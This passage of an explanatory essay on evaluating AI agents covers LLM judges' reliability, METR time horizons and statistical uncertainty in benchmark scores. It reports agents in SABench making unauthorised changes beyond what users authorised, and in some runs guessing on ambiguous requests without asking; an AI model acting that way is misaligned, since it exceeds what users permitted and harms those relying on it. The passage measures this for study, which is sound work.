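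*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) used a committee of three recent models: Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. On 30 runs from a benchmark called ClawsBench, the committee agreed with people on 24, or 80%, but it found only one of the five violations that people had found. A judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 25 runs. The committee's kappa was 0.14, which reflects its performance much better than the 80% does. The estimate is rough because there were only five violations, but percentage agreement overstates a judge's performance whenever violations are rare.

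Judges can also flag far too many violations. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a flight-booking agent and used an LLM judge to check four of its 20 rules. Two of the researchers labelled 208 cases by hand and almost always agreed with each other, but the judge matched their labels in only 39.6% of cases. One of the four rules, similar to one that Princeton's judge has to apply, required the agent to get explicit confirmation before making a change. Every violation of this rule that PROBE's judge reported was a false alarm.

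The same study shows that training a model against a faulty judge can increase false reports of violations. Mishra and colleagues trained a second model to provoke violations, using the judge's verdicts as part of its reward. Under one training method, reported violations of the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, but a check by ordinary code confirmed none of them. The researchers then replaced the judge with code.

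The wording of a rule can also affect the rating. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that rated one agent's run as safe all three times. It rated the same run as unsafe when the researchers moved an exception to the front of the policy without changing its meaning.

The largest of these comparisons used older models. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents. When the best judges called a run successful, they were right about 70% of the time. About 7% of GPT-4o mini's flags for unwanted side effects were correct. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tried newer judges on 292 of the runs. When these judges called a run successful, they were right 77% to 89% of the time, but they recognised only 35% to 65% of the successful runs. Newer judges therefore seem more cautious, but not necessarily more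 accurate.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their judge has reliability problems, and they leave comparing its safety verdicts with human judgments to future work. Their comparison between models is probably sounder than the violation rates, because the same judge graded every model. If the judge raised false alarms equally often for every model, the improvement would look smaller than it was.

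### Checking the actions with code

τ-bench's automatic check of the final database would catch most wrong refunds, the most common violation in Princeton's results, more dependably than GPT-4o can. But a skipped identity check leaves no trace in the final database. Fixed rules can also be too narrow. In Lù and colleagues' study, the benchmarks' own rule-based checks recognised only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful.

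Code can check the agent's individual actions as well as the final result. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this with SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised, and software counts any other changes the agent makes as violations, apart from minor bookkeeping. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. If the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, that is a violation, even if the reply to the customer is good.

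Across 11 models, the agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs and in 12.8% of the runs that counted as meeting the user's goal. The second figure includes runs on 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent is instructed to ask which one the user means. These tasks have no goal conditions, so the software counts every run as having met the goal, including the 38.8% in which the agent guessed. On the 156 clear tasks, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1% of successful runs, which is a fairer estimate of how often a successful run includes a violation.

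Models with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they make unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% and DeepSeek in 23.9%.

The check depends on the list of authorised changes, and people don't always agree about what belongs on it. Three human reviewers examined a sample of changes. In the 78 cases with a clear majority, the majority agreed with the software 72 times, but the reviewers had no clear majority in the other cases. SABench doesn't measure severity, so a harmless extra email to a customer counts the same as one that reveals a secret. It does record whether a change was visible outside the organisation, which was true of about half the runs with violations.

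On 115 of the tasks, the researchers also required confirmation before changes. This reduced violations by 52% to 71% in the three models they tested, but the share of runs that met the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the violations would have done.

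## How long a task a model can finish at a chosen success rate

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, so a success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how long the tasks were. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, combines length and success rate in a figure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a chosen success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

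The figure measures how long a task takes a person, though people sometimes misread it as the time an agent can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems.

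### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method. METR first works out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) When there are no usable times, researchers estimate how long the task would take a person. The suite that METR (2026) released in January has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.

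METR then puts a model in a scaffold, runs it six to eight times on each task and scores every run as a pass or a fail. Finally, it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula that simplifies to

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fit chooses two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

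horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 and about a tenth of it if β is 0.6.

### The 50% and 80% horizons

METR published its newest estimates on 20 November 2026 in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is presumably the 50% horizon. The length of task that leading models can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

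Horizons at 80% are much shorter. Estimates for three earlier models show how the ratio between the two levels has moved:

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 10 |

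The GPT-5 figures are METR's, as quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR's March note implies the 80% figure for Opus 4.6. If the ratio of GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon is also between 4 and 10, a 50% horizon of 40 hours would mean an 80% horizon of 4 to 10 hours.

The fitted curve may explain much of why models in the table seem to be becoming less dependable relative to what they can sometimes do. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of these, the fit can only accommodate the failures with a shallower curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly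 better.

METR also tried giving all the models the same slope, and so the same ratio. Of the versions METR tried, this one best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and it implies a ratio of about 5 for Opus 4.6. The apparent increase in the ratio from 4 to 10 is therefore weak evidence of a real trend.

### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve with only one number to fit. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time, and one failure ruins the task. This is the constant failure rate from classical reliability engineering, so the chance of success is e^(−λt). If the 50% horizon is h, then e^(−λh) must equal one half, which gives

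p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The horizon at success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5):

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.15 |
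| 99% | 1/69 |
| 99.9% | 1/693 |

On this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one work week, would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. The 99% horizon would reach any given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon did, or just under two years later if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

The model also shows how small errors compound. To have a 50% chance of completing 100 equal steps, an agent must get each step right 99.3% of the time. Halving its error rate per step, from 0.7% to 0.35%, would hardly change its score on a test of single steps, but would double its 50% horizon to about 200 steps.

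For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, against METR's 15, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. It agrees much less well with METR's curve for Opus 4.6:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's fitted curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 99% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |

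On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 does worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and better on very long ones.

### Repairing errors

An agent can repair many of its errors and still have a constant failure rate, although Ord took the good fit for early agents as indirect evidence that they were poor at recovering from mistakes. If an agent repairs three in four of its errors at every stage of a task, only a quarter are fatal, so its horizon is four times as long as if it repaired none, but the curve keeps the same shape.

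The success curve changes shape when the chance of repairing an error changes during the task. An agent that learns how a program works as it goes may get better at finding its own errors, and its success rate will then fall more slowly on long tasks than the mathematical model predicts. If an agent loses track of its earlier work, its success rate will fall faster than predicted.

People seem to be in the first group. In Kwa and colleagues' data, they succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and still on more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Ord calculates a constant-rate prediction of 6.25% at 12 hours, but this calculation halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, when it should square it. The correct prediction is 0.4%, so people exceed it by even more than Ord thought. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes,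 or that the data may mix people of different ability.

Mixing easy and hard tasks causes the same problem for agents. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent succeeds on 73% of one-hour tasks. If its failure rate were constant and the same for all tasks, it would succeed on 8% of eight-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 36%, nearly all of them easy ones. Its failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though the rate is constant within each task.

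Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that later analysts fitted more flexible curves, and that in 2026 Ord concluded that agents' failure rates probably fall during a task. Zhao proves that such curves can't support this conclusion. Whenever the fitted 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Opus 4.6, the same curve could come from agents whose failure rate falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

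Zhao also tested whether the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, which both readings of the curve assume. The open model Qwen3-8B worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on longer chains. The largest single cause was the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small models doing artificial sums, so the size of the effect may be quite different in METR's tasks. Still, the result is another reason why an agent that can complete a one-day task may not be able to complete a two-day task.

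### Coin flips and certainties

Like an average score, a horizon doesn't measure how consistently an agent performs when it repeats the same task. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour may have an even chance of solving each one-hour task, or it may always solve half of them and never solve the rest.

METR says that real agents fall between always getting the same result on a given task and having a 50% chance of success on every task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

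A model's horizon can therefore grow because the model becomes more reliable or because it becomes more capable, and the figure alone doesn't show which. If GPT-5 had always succeeded on the third of tasks on which it had mixed results, its success rate on tasks of this length would have risen from about 50% to about 67%. Its horizon would have grown too, even though it could already solve those tasks some of the time. The horizon would also have grown if GPT-5 had learned to solve some of the tasks it always failed, without becoming more consistent.

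METR already runs each task several times, so it could also report a horizon for succeeding on every one of several attempts, which would apply pass^k to task length. Zhao cites a 2026 analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the 50% horizon for four successes out of four was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one attempt. The two horizons would be equal if each agent either always or never solved a given task.

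The comparison also tests Ord's model. If the failure rate is constant, four attempts at a one-hour task carry the same risk of failure as one attempt at a four-hour task. The horizon for four successes in four attempts should then be a quarter of the horizon for one success. This holds even if some tasks are harder than others, as long as the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length. The measured drop is much smaller. Taken at face value, this means that the failure rate rises during a task, contrary to Ord's later view that it falls. A simpler explanation is that many long tasks require something the agent can't do at all, so it fails them on every attempt.

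### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

METR's estimates for the best models depend on a small number of tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could train its model on similar material, perhaps without meaning to. METR's January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. But GPT-5's 50% horizon rose by 55% under the new suite, mostly because of the different tasks and random variation between runs.

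To check whether public tasks affected its results, METR removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public in full. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR instead attributes the drop to how much a few tasks can change a horizon, which is itself a limitation of the measurement.

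The estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is 12 hours, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the estimate literally, noting that there are few very long tasks, that many of their human times are guesses, and that models can already do nearly everything in the suite. METR warns on its page, which predates the November update, that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the January suite. To address this, METR added longer tasks.

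The human times are uncertain too. METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. It estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set are more likely to be too high than too low, so the noise probably inflates the 50% horizons of the best models. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

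A separate reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR's trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, because the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they grow.

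But multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Success rates above 80%

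Many jobs require success rates far above 80%, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. It says that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. If one task in 50 had a scoring rule that wrongly failed every answer, a perfect model would score only 98%.

We can't safely extend the fitted curve to a 99% success rate. For Opus 4.6, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, while assuming a constant failure rate gives about 10 minutes. Both estimates start from the same 50% horizon, so the more than 30-fold difference comes only from the shape of the curve.

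METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That is a reasonable guess about how fast those horizons grow, but an operator who needs a 99% success rate has to know how long a task the model can finish that reliably.

### Tidy tasks and OpenAI's own research

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and software can score the results. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are harder to judge. METR acknowledges this difference and compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the whole result than when software scored it. The November update includes work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI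 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the OpenAI research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In August 2025, GPT-5 had already reached a 50% success rate on METR's tasks at a length of 2 hours 17 minutes. More than a year later, and with much better models, OpenAI's agents were still slightly below that rate on the company's own tasks of about the same length.

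The two figures aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI's is an estimate from everyday use, with no fixed set of tasks. The tasks its researchers choose to give the agents may get harder as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. The researchers also know their projects well, so a task that takes them three hours might take one of METR's contractors much longer.

The average also combines very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. A researcher who knows the kind of task can forecast success much better than by assuming 46%.

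Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success and finds that estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon. These estimates are converted from scores on a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR. The gap is also likely to be larger at 80% than at 50%, because when a workload mixes tasks that agents usually complete with tasks they usually fail, the overall success rate may reach 80% only for very short tasks, if at all. The factor of 33 is therefore a poor measure of how much METR's chart overstates what agents can do at work, but OpenAI's 46% is good evidence that the chart does overstate it.

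## How certain a score is

GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% on τ-bench's airline tasks comes from running each of 26 tasks three times. Running the same tasks three more times would probably give a slightly different figure, and running 26 other tasks of the same kind might give a very different one. The score's uncertainty depends on whether the reader wants to know how the model does on these particular tasks or on tasks of this kind.

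Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (report AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST). Benchmark accuracy is the expected success rate on the exact questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is the expected rate on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents. A company checking whether an update has broken its agent on a fixed set of test cases needs benchmark accuracy, while an airline that wants to know how its agent will handle next month's customers needs generalized accuracy. The average score is a reasonable estimate of either, but it is less certain for generalized accuracy.

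### 200 questions with five runs each

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and a model answers each one five times. On half the questions its chance of success is 0.9, and on the other half it is 0.5, so its true average is 70%. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the true value. With n questions, K runs of each, and a chance of success p that differs between questions, the formulas are

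benchmark accuracy: √( average of p(1 − p) / (nK) )

generalized accuracy: √( (variance of p + average of p(1 − p) / K) / n )

The average of p(1 − p) is (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, and the variance of p is 0.2² = 0.04. The standard error is therefore √(0.17 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points for benchmark accuracy and √(0.074 / 200) ≈ 1.9 points for generalized accuracy. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, so it is 70% ± 2.6 points for benchmark accuracy and 70% ± 3.8 points for generalized accuracy.

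A tester might instead treat all 1,000 runs as independent. This gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 points, which is slightly too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalized accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against this calculation because answering one question five times is not the same as answering five independent questions. That figure would be correct for 1,000 different questions answered once each.

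Testers don't know the true chances, but they can estimate both errors from the results. For generalized accuracy, they average the runs of each question, take the standard deviation of the 200 averages and divide it by √200. *scBench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse gene activity in single cells, calculates its intervals this way from three runs of each of 394 problems. For benchmark accuracy, testers need the variation between runs of the same question, so one run per question isn't enough. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, the usual formula for a simple average gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy.

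The difference can be large. For GPT-5.5, which had mixed results on five of the 26 airline tasks, the standard error is 2.9 points for benchmark accuracy and 6.9 for generalized accuracy. The model's success rate is therefore probably between 74% and 85% on these tasks, but between 66% and 93% on tasks like them.

### More runs or more questions

Using the same imaginary model, the standard errors in percentage points are:

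| Questions | Runs of each | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 200 | unlimited | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

More runs reduce the error that comes from luck on individual attempts, but the choice of questions still leaves an error of 1.4 points however often the model repeats the same 200. Only adding questions reduces that part. With the same number of attempts, a tester could run 1,000 questions once instead of 200 questions five times and learn more about generalized accuracy, but nothing about consistency.

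A consistent agent can have a less certain score than an erratic one. The steady agent described earlier always solves the same 60 tasks in 100, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60% every time and has no error. But its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 4.9 points, because another 100 tasks might contain more or fewer that it can solve. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task, and after five runs its standard error is 2.2 points on both measures.

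In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between identical runs. They tested three open models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one scaffold, and its ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The simple formula for 500 tasks gives 1.9 points because it also counts variation from the choice of tasks. That choice accounts for nearly half of the variance in the agent's score, and repeated runs on the same tasks would not reveal it.

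Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point improvement on the same 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. If the gap between two agents' chances of success varies from task to task with a standard deviation above 16 points, no number of runs on those tasks would reliably detect a two-point improvement on tasks in general.

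Lowering the temperature is not a good way to make a score more certain. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, which only more questions can reduce. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero, with the same scaffold.

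### Comparing two models

GPT-5.5 scored 19 points higher on the airline tasks than GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning. The standard errors for generalized accuracy are 6.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 8.7 points for GPT-5.2. If the two models had attempted different tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(6.9² + 8.7²), or 11.1 points. The 95% interval would then run from −3 to 41 points, which includes zero, so the gap could be due to chance.

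But both models attempted the same tasks, and models tend to agree about which tasks are hard. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each task and then calculating the standard error of those differences. In terms of the separate standard errors, it is

√( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B )

where r is the correlation between the two models' results. If r is 0.5 here, the standard error falls to 8.0 points and the interval runs from 4 to 35, which excludes zero. The tester doesn't have to run anything extra, but needs the result for each task, and many reports publish only the averages.

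Miller illustrates the method with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics test (standard error 0.7), while Dreadnought leads by 3.1 on a coding test (standard error 2.1) and 2.7 on a multilingual one (standard error 1.7). Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant. Miller suggests a careful analyst would tend to reverse the first impression that Dreadnought is better. That goes too far, because the interval for Galleon's multilingual score minus Dreadnought's runs from −6.1 to +0.7, which is still mostly in Dreadnought's favour.

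Testers can also work out beforehand how many questions they will need. To detect a true difference of δ four times in five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, Miller's formula is

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

where ω² is the variance between questions of the difference in the models' chances, σ² is a model's average variance between runs, and K is its number of runs. In one example the models' scores on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a correlation of 0.5 and don't vary between runs. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. This uses an ω² of 1/9, but those assumptions give 1/12, so about 730 questions would do. On a benchmark of 198 questions with typical variation between runs, going from one run to ten would lower the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.

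Failing to detect a difference doesn't show that two models are equally good. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examines claims that a compressed model, which stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, is as good as the original. To support such a claim, a tester first has to choose a margin, such as two points, and then show that the difference is smaller. The number of questions depends on how often the models disagree:

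n = 6.18 × (share of questions on which only one model is right) / margin²

In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics questions. One version was right and the other wrong on 9.1% of the questions, and the reverse was true on 8.5%. Showing that the versions were within two points of each other would take 2,730 questions, even with the paired method, which compares the two models' answers question by question. Across 1,707 comparisons from public data, this method typically needed about a quarter as many questions as treating the two models' results as independent.

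### Questions in groups and small benchmarks

Questions about the same passage of text tend to be easy or hard together, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated ones. To allow for this, Miller uses clustered standard errors, which add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

SE = (1/n) × √( sum over groups of (sum of (score − average score) in the group)² )

If the deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, they accumulate and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correction roughly tripled an Anthropic model's standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The questions therefore gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. Five runs of one question are also a group,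 and applying this formula to the 1,000 runs in the first example gives the correct 1.9 points.

These methods need many questions or groups because they assume that averages follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Clustered intervals were also too narrow on small benchmarks. The intervals above for GPT-5.5 are therefore probably somewhat too narrow, since they are based on 26 tasks.

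The standard formula fails completely when a model gets everything right. After 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. For single runs of independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval,

( s + z²/2n ± z√( s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

where s is the score and z is 1.96. For 20 out of 20 this gives 84% to 100%, close to what the 3/n rule for failure-free runs would suggest.

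### The generalized linear mixed model

All the methods so far start from averages. Keller and colleagues recommend also considering a generalized linear mixed model, an established tool in other sciences that few AI evaluators use. It estimates the abilities of the models and the difficulty of the questions together. A basic version is

ln( p_mi / (1 − p_mi) ) = a_m − d_i, with d_i drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ²

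Here p_mi is the chance that model m answers question i correctly in one run, a_m is the model's ability and d_i is the question's difficulty. The left side is the log-odds, which is 0 for an even chance and 2.2 for a chance of 0.9. The statistical model is "generalized" because it uses log-odds to keep every chance between 0 and 1, and "linear" because the right side is a sum. It is "mixed" because it treats the abilities as fixed numbers and the difficulties as a random sample from a wider set.

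In the example with 200 questions, the model's ability is 1.1, and the difficulties are −1.1 for the easy questions and 1.1 for the hard ones. If its ability rose by 1, its chance of answering correctly would rise from 90% to 96% on an easy question and from 50% to 73% on a hard one. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator has to average the chances over all difficulties, which gives 70% for the model's current ability. Using only the chance on a question of average difficulty would give 75%, which is too high.

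The variance σ² shows how much questions differ in difficulty. If σ² is large, most questions are either far below or far above the system's ability, so it gets nearly the same result on each question every time it runs. If σ² is small, the system has a similar chance of answering each question correctly, and much more of the variation is between runs. The statistical model can therefore help distinguish a steady system from an erratic one.

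### NIST's test of 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried the method on simulated data and then on 22 leading language models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The method gave correct estimates of generalized accuracy, with narrower intervals than calculations from averages. On GPQA-Diamond, simple averages, repeated runs and the mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, with intervals that narrowed in that order. NIST also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A model's lead on a leaderboard can therefore be real for that benchmark without being good evidence of how the models compare on other questions.

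The estimated difficulties showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were particularly hard for these models. These estimates were only weakly related to the difficulty labels that the question writers assigned. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. The labels are therefore a poor way to select questions for a harder version of the benchmark.

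Tasks with similar average scores can differ in how their results vary. In BIG-Bench Hard, models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. Results on the table problems varied more between questions, but less between repeated runs of the same question, than results on the fallacies. Taking the most common of several answers to each question is therefore more likely to help with the fallacies, while adding questions is a better way to measure performance on the table problems.

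### When the assumptions fail

The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, and NIST's favourable results are for mixed models that fit the data well. The basic equation assumes that difficulties follow a bell curve. In the example, the difficulties take only two values, but this matters little because a bell curve with the same mean and spread would give an accuracy of 71% instead of 70%.

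The problem is more serious when different questions are hard for different models. Suppose model A has a 0.9 chance on the first 100 questions and 0.5 on the others, and model B has the reverse. Every question is then equally hard on average, so the basic equation attributes all the variation to luck between runs. After five runs, it gives a standard error of about 2.0 points for the difference between the models, but the correct figure for generalized accuracy is 3.4. After 100 runs, it gives 0.5 instead of 2.9. Adding another random term for each pairing of a model with a question corrects this.

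*On the Limits and Opportunities of AI Reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human criticisms of scientific papers. In a paired analysis, the difference in correctness between GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewer was barely significant, with a p-value of 0.046. A mixed model of the same data gave a p-value below 0.001. The study attributes this to the mixed model's greater statistical power, but the model's equation has no term for a reviewer who does unusually well or badly on a particular paper, so some of the extra certainty may be false.

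Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, include such a term and add others for the scaffold. In a shortened form, their equation for one benchmark is

log-odds = baseline + task + model + scaffold + (model × task) + (scaffold × task) + (model × scaffold)

A statistical model fitted to results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and another collection was used to estimate how well the rankings would carry over to new tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves, which would also have to hold with other scaffolds, scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the scores for models by at most about 0.10, because adding tasks doesn't average out the effect of a scaffold. These estimates are rough because the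 Leaderboard's benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, but they support reading agent leaderboards only as rankings of complete systems.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends a Bayesian version of the mixed model, partly because it gives stable estimates from fewer than 20 results per evaluation by combining information from similar tasks. With so little data, though, those estimates depend heavily on how similar the analyst assumes the tasks to be.

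Generalized accuracy assumes that the benchmark is a random sample of the wider set of questions, and no formula can correct for an unrepresentative sample. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, found that only 17.1% of 445 benchmarks used any random sampling. For example, the seed questions in Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, were chosen because at least one of five reference models got them wrong. A narrow interval around a score on that exam would apply to other questions chosen the same way, not to easy questions in general.

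### How often published scores come with an interval

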